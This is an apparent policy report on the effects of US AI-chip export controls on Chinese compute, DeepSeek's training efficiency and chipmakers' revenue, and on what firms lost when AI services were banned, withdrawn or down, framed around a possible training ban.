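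Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up that stockpile in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, but that they will provide only 880,000 H100 equivalents of computing power, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. About 510,000 of these chips will use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory and are meant for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request. Only about 240,000 will combine Huawei's newest design with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

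### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek released V3, the base model for its better-known R1, in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that compute quickly but exchange data with each other slowly, which Chinese companies could buy until October 2023. The V3 technical report describes three main ways of saving compute.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses. A router picks eight of the 256 for each token. Google researchers had developed this design, called mixture of experts, years before the controls. By the rule of thumb, training takes 6 × 37 billion operations per token instead of 6 × 671 billion, a reduction of 94%. The reduction in compute for a given quality is smaller, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would probably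 perform better. The chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number takes and can double the speed of calculation, but with so few digits, rounding errors can build up and ruin a training run. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large value would not wipe out the detail in the rest. It also used higher precision for adding up partial results and for the most sensitive parts of the model. In tests on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

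The third saving came from working around the H800's slow connections. Because the experts sit on different chips, every token must travel to the chips that hold its eight experts and back. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the calculations, so chips that waited for each transfer would have been idle about half the time. Its engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines, reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, and scheduled the work so that one batch of tokens travelled while the chips processed another. This third saving is the clearest case of the controls shaping a design, because mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic save money on any chip.

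DeepSeek reported the following chip time:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The $5.58 million is the cost of the chip hours at an assumed rental price. As DeepSeek states in its report, the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design and data. It also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for 10% to 23% of spending on research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research compute cost about $24 million to $56 million, still very little by American standards.

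The small number of operations used to train V3 is more impressive than the price. Pretraining took 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of what Meta had used five months earlier for Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 beat on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Part of the difference comes from Meta's choice of a design that uses every parameter for every token, which requires more computation, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's lead over American developers in general.

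### China's share of compute and the lag of its models

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ because they count different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, rented computers and chips from the smaller Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a later estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk's estimate for China, which includes rentals, is 2.8 million H100 equivalents. That would be 14% of the 20 million that chipmakers had sold.

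China's largest projects are also smaller than America's. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

China's best models are much closer to the leaders than these shares suggest. Most of them are open-weight, so the lag of open-weight models is a reasonable measure of China's position. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open model on an index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in those 29 days.

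| Measure | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Cybersecurity, UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the second from a later Epoch AI analysis. The cybersecurity figures come from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry's figure is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

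The true gap is probably wider than the general figures show. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. Raschka adds that closed labs may reach a given score internally well before they release a model that does.

The lag also has causes other than access to chips. Amazon can buy any chip, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi. Companies with strong models usually keep them closed, so comparing open and closed models partly measures business strategy.

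A three-month lag is surprisingly short for a country with a tenth of the compute. At the usual rate of efficiency gains, it would take about two years to match a leading model using a tenth of its training operations. Even at the much faster rates MIRI estimates for followers, it would take seven to ten months. Chinese labs must therefore be concentrating their compute on a few large runs, training on chips not counted in the ownership figures, or learning from American models in ways that save even more compute than MIRI estimated, and they are probably doing all three.

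### What studies of software and patents found

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how programmers reacted to four major US policy events by counting forks of projects related to language models on the code-sharing site GitHub. A fork is a copy of a software project that a programmer makes in order to change it. Around the events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. The difference of 0.131 is one extra fork per project about every eight weeks. It was largest around the export controls that directly restricted compute.

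After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save compute, such as model compression and more efficient inference. The timing supports a link with the controls, but Jin and colleagues describe it only as an association. Chinese companies were releasing strong open models in the same years, and the government was already promoting open-source software before the controls. Forking a project also takes a programmer almost no effort, so forks are weak evidence of better models.

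*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare patents in technologies under US restrictions with patents in other fields. American applications for patents in China fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields, while applications there by Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. This suggests that American companies lost interest in a market they could no longer serve, and that Chinese invention did not decline. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, which the study tentatively attributes to the loss of American customers.

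*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links 6.7 million Chinese patents to scientific papers that share their phrases, to see which countries' research the patents drew on. Chinese innovation has become more self-reliant, so cutting China off from American science would do less harm now than it once would have. Chips are different, because Chinese engineers who know the research on memory chips still need a factory that can make them.

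None of these studies measures investment or productivity at Chinese AI developers. Investment would also be hard to interpret, because a company that must pay 3.4 times as much for the same compute may spend more and still get less. An economist who looked only at capital expenditure could mistake an increase caused by the controls for a sign of strength. A better study would compare how much compute similar Chinese and foreign companies obtained per dollar, before and after each rule.

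### Did the controls slow China or push it forward?

Supporters of the controls think the restrictions held China back and would have done more with better enforcement. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's shortage will grow as models need more compute, and that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That many H200s would also have doubled China's total computing power, as estimated by ChinaTalk. But at an assumed $30,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion of sales in the third quarter amounted to only about 80,000 chips. CFR also claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's output for 2026.

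Critics think the controls made Chinese engineers more efficient and gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings argument that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use compute efficiently. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train new ones.

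| Evidence | If controls mainly slowed China | If controls mainly pushed it forward | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of world compute | Falls | Recovers as Chinese chips replace imports | Fell up to the end of 2025, and Huawei may lose more ground to Nvidia |
| Lag of Chinese models | Grows as training runs get larger | Shrinks | Three to four months in general ability, with no clear trend |
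| Research on saving compute | Grows as fast as elsewhere | Grows faster in China | Grew faster in China |
| Demand for foreign chips | Stays high | Fades | Companies kept smuggling and renting, while Beijing refused most H200s |

The evidence on compute fits the supporters' view much better. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of computing power only after official Nvidia sales had stopped, which shows that Chinese buyers had lost their preferred supplier. Huawei's output was still too small to make up the difference.

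Critics are right that the controls encouraged efficiency, and DeepSeek's work on slow connections between chips is a good example. But American developers have a strong incentive to copy published methods and can apply them to far more chips. Efficiency therefore helps a restricted developer make better models, but it doesn't necessarily close the gap with American developers.

The controls' effect on China's models is much less clear than their effect on its compute. If Chinese developers had been free to buy any chips, they might have caught up completely, or they might have stayed a few months behind because they had less money. Chinese AI firms earn so much less than OpenAI and Anthropic that some of them could not have afforded as many chips as American firms anyway. Most likely, the controls delayed Chinese developers by some months and cost them a good deal of money, and the harm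 would have been greater without smuggling, rentals and copying. A crackdown on rentals would test this. If China's lag then doubled during 2027, that would be strong evidence that access to foreign chips had been keeping it short.

### Why a training ban would work differently

A developer short of chips can still use all the chips it has for one large training run if it thinks the result will be worth it. A training ban would forbid that run regardless of its expected value but allow smaller ones. DeepSeek's V3, the best-known model to come out of the shortage, used about a third of the compute allowed under a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and would have been legal under either threshold considered here.

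The two policies also have opposite effects on the price of compute. Export controls made chips scarce in China, so labs there had to choose between using them for research and using them to serve customers. A training ban would free chips for inference, so a lab that could not train its next model could still serve everyone who wanted the current one. Its researchers would not need to save chips, but they would have a strong reason to get more from each permitted operation.

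Chinese developers have also benefited from American companies' continued training of larger models, which showed what was possible and provided outputs to learn from. A worldwide ban would stop the leading companies too, so China's short lag does not show how fast the whole industry would progress under one. The lag is better evidence about a ban in one country, where developers could rent computers abroad and learn from foreign models, as Chinese labs have done, unless the law also applied to their activities abroad.

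Chip controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers, whereas a training ban would take orders for training chips away from both Huawei and Nvidia. Chip controls are also harder to reverse than a training ban would be. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again in 2025, Beijing had its own reasons to keep the chip out, and sales did not resume. Developers could resume training as soon as a ban was lifted, because the chips would still be in the data centres.

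## What did export controls cost the companies that sell chips?

American companies lost their Chinese customers because of the same controls that left Chinese developers short of chips. A training ban would also take away orders chipmakers expected, so these losses are a useful comparison. Most of the statistical evidence covers ordinary suppliers before the AI boom, and most of the evidence on AI chips comes from Nvidia.

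### When a customer goes on a US blacklist

The US Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that American firms may not freely supply. To supply companies on the strictest lists, exporters need a licence, which the department usually refuses. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what happened to American suppliers when a Chinese customer was added to one of these lists.

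The share-price test covers 156 suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022. The tests on company accounts cover 655 American firms that export to China, 126 of which were affected. Crosignani and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing each affected supplier with exporters of similar size in the same industry whose Chinese customers were never listed or were listed later. They followed the firms from three years before a listing to three years after.

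| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share price, 20 trading days after the announcement | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit relative to assets | down by a quarter of its average |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Capital expenditure | no clear change |
| Term loans from large banks | −47% |
| Number of customers | −13% |
| Number of American customers | no clear change |

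(The percentages for loans and customers are derived from the study's regression coefficients.) Banks also charged affected suppliers higher interest rates and lent to them for shorter periods.

Suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Over the next three years, they gained no significant number of customers in the United States, and the shares of their customers in Europe and allied Asian countries did not rise. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese firms that were not on any list, probably because they feared those firms would resell the goods or face controls next. They formed fewer new relationships with Chinese customers, too. Crosignani and colleagues report a drop of 60% to 68%, but their coefficients imply about 40%. The higher figures seem to come from a dropped minus sign.

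The study's best-known result is a $130 billion loss of market value, calculated by multiplying an average loss of $857 million by 156 suppliers. Much of that loss may have been temporary. In a later paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds sold shares in the affected suppliers and that the share prices later recovered. Forced or nervous selling could explain both the fall and the recovery, though investors may also have demanded a higher return for holding riskier shares.

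The falls in revenue and employment are firmer evidence of lasting harm. But for these tests, Crosignani and colleagues excluded 17 cases in which a later listing of the same customer had lowered the supplier's share price more than an earlier one. This exclusion probably makes the average effect look somewhat larger. They report similar but noisier results with those cases included.

A US Census Bureau paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, found a similar pattern after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected firms also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The drop in exports to other countries suggests that firms did not simply redirect their goods.

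### What Nvidia lost on the H20

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before then and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. Its forecast for the following quarter allowed for $8 billion of lost H20 sales, according to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

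Sales barely recovered after Washington began granting licences in August 2025. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* puts H20 revenue under those licences at about $60 million. Sales of the stronger H200 made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). H200 sales then rose, but Nvidia stopped shipping in November without giving a reason (Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

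| Quarter ending | H20 and H200 sales to China | Lost sales, by Nvidia's account |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| July 2025 | none | $8 billion (forecast) |
| October 2025 and January 2026 together | about $60 million | no figure |
| April 2026 | none | no figure |
| July 2026 | under $0.9 billion | no figure |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | no figure |

If Nvidia had gone on losing $8 billion a quarter, the total would have reached $26.5 billion by January 2026. Its executive pay plan implies a similar estimate. The Energy Mag reports that the plan's top revenue goal for the year fell by $30 billion after the H20 restriction, from $190 billion to $160 billion. Nvidia's actual revenue was $215.9 billion, well above the original goal.

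China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell steeply. The yearly figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* and the quarterly ones from Nvidia (2026). Both classify customers by where they are headquartered.

| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
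| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.7 billion | $44.1 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | $81.6 billion | 6% |

(Older news reports count by billing address, which gives different numbers. On that basis, Fortune (2025) reported a fall in Chinese sales from $3.7 billion to only $2.8 billion in the year to July 2025.)

The fall in Chinese customers' share of Nvidia's sales exaggerates the loss. Nvidia's other sales more than doubled in the year to early 2026, so the Chinese share would have dropped from 22% to 11% even if Chinese customers had spent the same amount. Their spending for the quarter fell by $5.1 billion from a year before. But they might also have wanted more chips by then. If their purchases had grown as fast as everyone else's, they would have spent $21.6 billion, which is $17 billion more than they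 did. The true loss of Chinese sales for the quarter was probably between $5.1 billion and $17 billion.

American rules caused only part of Nvidia's losses. Quartz reported in 2025 that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from using the H20, citing security concerns, and Beijing later turned away most H200s. Some of Nvidia's losses from the second half of 2025 onward would probably have occurred even if Washington had lifted every restriction.

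### AMD and the equipment makers

AMD's MI308, which competes with the H20, needed a licence from the same month. AMD warned of up to $800 million in charges and estimated $1.5 billion in lost sales for 2025, about 4% of that year's revenue.

Companies that make chipmaking machines at first expected to lose a lot of revenue. After the October 2022 rules, Lam Research predicted it would lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, and Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million in the quarter when the rules took effect. But China soon became a more important market for them. It accounted for 42% of Lam's revenue in the year to June 2024 and 37% of Applied Materials' in the year to October 2024. At ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, China's share of sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024.

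Chinese chipmakers were buying machines for older types of chip, which the rules still allowed, and many wanted them before the rules tightened. Weak demand from memory makers elsewhere also raised China's share. Crosignani and colleagues give ASML as an example of a foreign supplier that gained when the United States restricted American technology, until the Dutch government imposed its own limits. Machines bought early to avoid tighter rules leave fewer sales for later years.

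### Do lost sales mean less research?

Chip companies argue that the controls will eventually weaken the American lead they are meant to protect. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) sets out the reasoning. A chip company spends heavily on research before it sells any chips, so it needs a large market to spread the cost. If a company spends $2 billion on a design and sells a million chips, each chip must bring in $2,000 to cover that cost. If it sells a fifth fewer, each must bring in $2,500. The company then has to raise prices, accept less profit or spend less on the next design.

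In the best-known estimate based on this argument, the Boston Consulting Group predicted in 2020 that American chip companies would lose 16% of their revenue within a few years if the restrictions of the time stayed in place, and 37% if the United States stopped all chip sales to China. It expected deep cuts in research to follow. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned the study. ITIF, a Washington think tank, also receives money from technology companies. Both had reason to stress the costs of controls, though their funding does not make the argument wrong.

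The New York Fed study is often used to support the argument, although Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending and found no fall in the investment they did measure. CEPA, another think tank, cites the study in arguing that the controls deprive American firms of revenue they need to keep their lead.

Nvidia spent about $6.3 billion on research in the quarter to April 2026, up from $4.0 billion a year earlier, while its Chinese sales halved. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, so a shortage of cash was not limiting its research. The argument that lost sales reduce research is more plausible for a smaller company with thin profits, or for one that loses so many buyers that a new design is no longer worth developing.

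### Did other buyers take the chips?

Supporters of the controls can reply that AI chips were scarce, so a chip that Nvidia could not sell to China went to someone else. The seller's net loss depends on how much it recovers:

lost profit = planned sales − resale revenue − production costs avoided

Suppose a company expected to sell $10 billion of chips to China, and the chips cost $4 billion to make.

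| Case | Resale revenue | Costs avoided | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells all of them elsewhere at full price | $10 billion | none | none |
| Sells all of them elsewhere at a 10% discount | $9 billion | none | $1 billion |
| Sells half at a 10% discount and never makes the rest | $4.5 billion | $2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Sells half at a 10% discount and scraps the rest | $4.5 billion | none | $5.5 billion |
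| Scraps all of them | none | none | $10 billion |

Nvidia's finished H20s were close to the bottom of this table at first, because customers who could buy better chips had little use for them. But in the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million, or 4%, of its earlier charge (Nvidia, 2025). Reusing materials also helped keep the charge below the $5.5 billion Nvidia had originally expected.

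Manufacturing capacity is much easier to redirect than finished chips. A foundry can switch its production lines to another design, and memory makers can sell to another buyer, but this takes time, and Nvidia's lead times exceed a year for some products. Nvidia could therefore lose several billion dollars of sales in the first few months but very little a year or two later.

Nvidia's later results support this view. Total revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier, and its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company with plenty of unused capacity would be unlikely to commit to buying so much more. But fast growth does not prove that Nvidia resold everything, because with Chinese orders as well it might have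 booked more capacity in 2025 and sold more in 2026.

Nvidia found plenty of replacement customers, but the suppliers in the New York Fed study found none. Most of those suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery in markets with no general shortage, so no other buyers were waiting for the goods they could no longer export. Export controls therefore cost a seller much less in a boom than in a normal market.

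### What if Chinese rivals take over?

Even if Nvidia resold elsewhere all the chips it could not sell to China, it could still lose the Chinese market permanently. While Nvidia is absent, Chinese chipmakers earn money from customers it would have served, programmers learn to use Chinese chips, and larger production runs lower the chipmakers' costs. The chipmakers could then compete with Nvidia in other countries. Jensen Huang made this case for years while he ran Nvidia. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

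At its late-2026 rate, Nvidia sells about $460 billion a year. Losing 5% of that to Chinese rivals would cost it $23 billion a year, almost as much as its highest annual sales to China.

Crosignani and colleagues found that the Chinese companies on the lists had already begun replacing suppliers. They formed roughly 50% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable firms did, and their total number of suppliers did not fall. Suppliers in allied countries that sold to the listed companies also gained, with revenue 14% to 17% higher than that of similar firms.

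In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a debate with Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the study, the defender of export controls accepts that they reduce American companies' sales but thinks those companies' position relative to foreign rivals matters more. The defender argues that the danger comes from foreign suppliers who fill the gap and help China develop substitutes, and that the remedy is to make allies adopt the same controls.

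The delayed cost had hardly appeared by late 2026. Huawei's output was still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and most of its customers were in China. If Chinese chips start to win large orders in the Middle East or Southeast Asia, the cost of the controls will look much higher.

### Why resale would not protect sellers under a training ban

Export controls removed one group of buyers while others were short of chips. A training ban would reduce demand from the largest buyers all at once. Suppose a company can make 100,000 chips a month and customers want 115,000 at the current price. If an export control blocks 10,000 orders from China, the company still has 105,000 orders and sells everything it makes. If a training ban removes 30,000 orders instead, only 85,000 remain, and the company must leave 15% of its chips unsold or cut its prices.

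Nvidia's sales are also concentrated among the companies a ban would affect. Hyperscalers provided $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Chinese customers, by contrast, never provided more than about a fifth of its revenue in the three years before the H20 restriction. Under a ban, AI labs and cloud companies would have spare training chips to rent out, so some of Nvidia's best customers would compete with it.

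Unsold chips would be more useful than the H20s were, because Nvidia would eventually sell them as demand for inference grew. Until then, it might have to accept lower prices.

Nvidia's larger risk is the supplies it has already promised to buy. If a ban reduced customers' orders by a quarter, in line with the main estimate for the whole industry, and made a quarter of Nvidia's $390 billion in supply commitments useless, the company would have to write off about $98 billion, more than twenty times the H20 charge. This is an upper limit, because Nvidia could postpone deliveries and use many of the parts in inference chips. But suppliers would have less reason to be flexible than in 2025, when other chip buyers were competing for their capacity.

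A ban would also test the research-budget argument more severely than export controls have. If Nvidia had lost 25% of its sales in the three months to April 2026, its operating profit would have fallen from about $54 billion to $38 billion, still six times what it spent on research. It could afford to develop the next chip but would have less reason to, because the customers most eager for faster training chips could no longer use them for their largest runs. It would probably shift research towards chips that make inference cheaper. Smaller chip designers that depend on a few training customers might not survive long enough to do the same.

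## What happened when firms lost access to AI services or to new data-centre capacity?

Nvidia lost its Chinese customers and sold its chips elsewhere. Businesses can also lose an AI service when a regulator blocks it, its owner withdraws it or its servers fail, and cloud companies can lose permission to build data centres. A training ban would not shut down existing services or data centres, so these events are only indirect evidence of its effects, but they show how quickly businesses find substitutes and what they lose in the meantime.

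### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. The ban was sudden and applied only to Italy, so economists could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two business days, the chance that an Italian user published a new version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. They report this as a fall of around 50% in output, but it covers only software releases. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their total activity did not fall, and the effect on releases disappeared over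 the next three business days.

A year later, the same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different result. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and examined four working days before the ban and four after it began. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub since 2017, were about 10% more likely to do productive work on the site in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users were about as active as before but closed fewer issues (bug reports and other requests).

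ChatGPT's mistakes may explain why beginners did better without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and beginners would have had the most trouble spotting the errors. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not rule out that ChatGPT simply distracted beginners.

The later paper is better evidence because it covers more people and does not depend on one rare event. Neither paper shows what a long ban would do. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of programmers on GitHub, points out that the work on Italy covers only the immediate aftermath of the ban. Italians could also get round it. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose sharply, and GitHub Copilot remained available.

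People also relied on AI much less in 2023. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, and programmers mostly used it to answer questions or draft short pieces of code. Anthropic reports that by 2026, users of Claude Code, its programming tool, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. A programmer who lost such a tool with nothing to replace it would surely lose more than an Italian programmer did in 2023.

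### Did the ban hurt Italian companies?

Investors seem to have reacted much more strongly than programmers. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that during the ban, shares in Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones. Providers of professional, scientific and technological services suffered most, according to Washington University in St. Louis, where Bertomeu works. In a draft dated three days later, Bertomeu and colleagues add that smaller companies lost more.

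A 9% loss is too large to be the direct effect of four weeks without a chatbot. If a company is worth 15 years of profits, earning nothing for four weeks would cost it only about 0.5% of its value. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that regulators would block other AI tools. Something else may also have hurt the same industries that month. Its effect would be hard to separate from the ban's in this study, because every exposed company faced the ban at the same time.

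A later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, is more convincing because it compares financial analysts in Italy and abroad who covered the same firm. During the ban, the Italians' reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text, and the Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. News about the firm would have reached both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

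### Outages and stock trading

Outages usually end within hours, which is too soon to show lasting harm. But researchers can study many of them, and their timing is rarely related to the customers' own business.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors were trading with its help. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Singapore Management University, where two of them work. The effect was stronger for companies with fresh news and for those with more short-term institutional investors, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that private investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages.

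These figures are evidence that investors used AI early, but they overstate the harm to the economy. An investor who waits until the afternoon to buy a share loses little, and when one trader misses a profit, another often gains it. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds using generative AI earned 3% to 5% more a year, after adjusting for risk, than those that did not, while other kinds of fund saw no significant gain. The public would lose mainly through less accurate share prices, since Cheng and colleagues find that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run.

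### Outages of coding tools in 2025 and 2026

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, studied a period when people relied on AI far more. He compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers and matched it with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders write programs that, for example, buy a token on one exchange and sell it at a higher price on another within a single transaction. The blockchain records when a trader releases a new program and every trade the program makes, so Wu could measure the effect of outages on writing software separately from their effect on running it.

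| Time since an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic | Traders releasing new programs, relative to normal | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Over the four days, traders' release activity was about 15% below normal, a total shortfall of roughly 60% of one normal day's releases. Existing programs kept trading, and the number of arbitrage trades (those that exploit price differences) stayed within a few percent of normal. Only forced sales of borrowers' collateral were well below their usual level during outages. Wu could not explain this, but the outages may have fallen on calm days, when few borrowers were in trouble.

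The effect was weaker on Base, a cheaper blockchain linked to Ethereum. The number of traders releasing programs there fell by 12% two days after an outage, but the number of releases per hour did not change when outages at all providers were analysed together. These traders also rewrite their software constantly, so an eight-hour outage would probably affect an ordinary company's software department less.

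Workers can keep some of the benefit of AI after losing access to it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-service workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned better routines from it. New staff would not have learned those routines, so the loss would probably grow as people changed jobs.

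All these outage studies measure what existing models are worth, and users would keep those models under a training ban.

### Withdrawals by suppliers and governments

OpenAI began blocking direct connections to its models from China in July 2024, after giving developers about two weeks' notice. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered the developers free usage or help moving to Chinese models. Some companies could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

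Anthropic went further in September 2025 by barring companies from its services if they were more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, even if they operated elsewhere. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. ByteDance's coding tool Trae dropped Claude two months later and kept offering models from other suppliers.

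On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon had six months, according to PBS.

Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026) reports that the State, Treasury and Health departments stopped using Claude on the Monday. The State Department replaced it in its internal chatbot within one working day, but with a worse model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which dated from the previous year and which The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls outdated.

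The Pentagon needed much longer to replace Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that retraining the people who rely on a model takes far longer than changing the model on a classified network, which takes minutes. In June, the Defense Department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

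Civilian agencies soon regained access to Anthropic's products, which the government's purchasing agency restored after a court suspended Trump's order on 26 March (GSA (2026)). The Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk remained in dispute. A California judge found the label unlawful in August (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but an appeals court upheld it in September (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Because the rules changed so often, any company that sold to the government had good reason to keep a second AI supplier ready.

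| Who lost access | What they lost | What they switched to | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in Italy, 2023 | ChatGPT | Workarounds such as virtual private networks | Days |
| Developers in China, 2024 | Direct access to OpenAI's models | Chinese models, or OpenAI's through Microsoft | About two weeks' notice |
| Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | Claude | Other suppliers' models | About two months at Trae |
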